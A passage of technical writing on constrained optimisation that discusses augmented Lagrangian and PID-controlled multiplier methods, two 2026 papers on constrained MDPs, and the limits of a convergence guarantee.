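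The link between the two methods also no longer holds if the model takes several steps for each change of the weight or uses second-order updates. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian in those cases. A larger ω damps oscillations and makes more solutions reachable, but too large an ω slows training.

In a reinforcement learning experiment by Ding and colleagues, a related controller (PID, which also responds to how fast the error changes) hardly oscillated but ended with a reward far below the optimum. This is another reason for caution, although all the methods used the same step size, so better tuning might have helped.

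Two papers from 2026 apply similar corrections to constrained MDPs. A lemma in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) bounds a quantity that loses half its square and gains a fixed disturbance D at each step. After k steps, the bound is 2/k + √(2D), which falls quickly at first and then levels off unless D also shrinks.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adds a quadratic correction that acts only while the agent exceeds its budget. The correction is weaker where the cost is more sensitive to the network's parameters, because a small change there could overshoot. In simulated navigation and locomotion tasks, agents trained this way got back within budget faster, and earned more reward within it, than agents trained with other primal–dual and penalty methods.

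The convergence theorem guarantees only an approximately stationary point, where small changes to the parameters make almost no difference, after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁶. This is weaker than optimality, since even the worst point on the quarter circle for the ordinary penalised loss is stationary.
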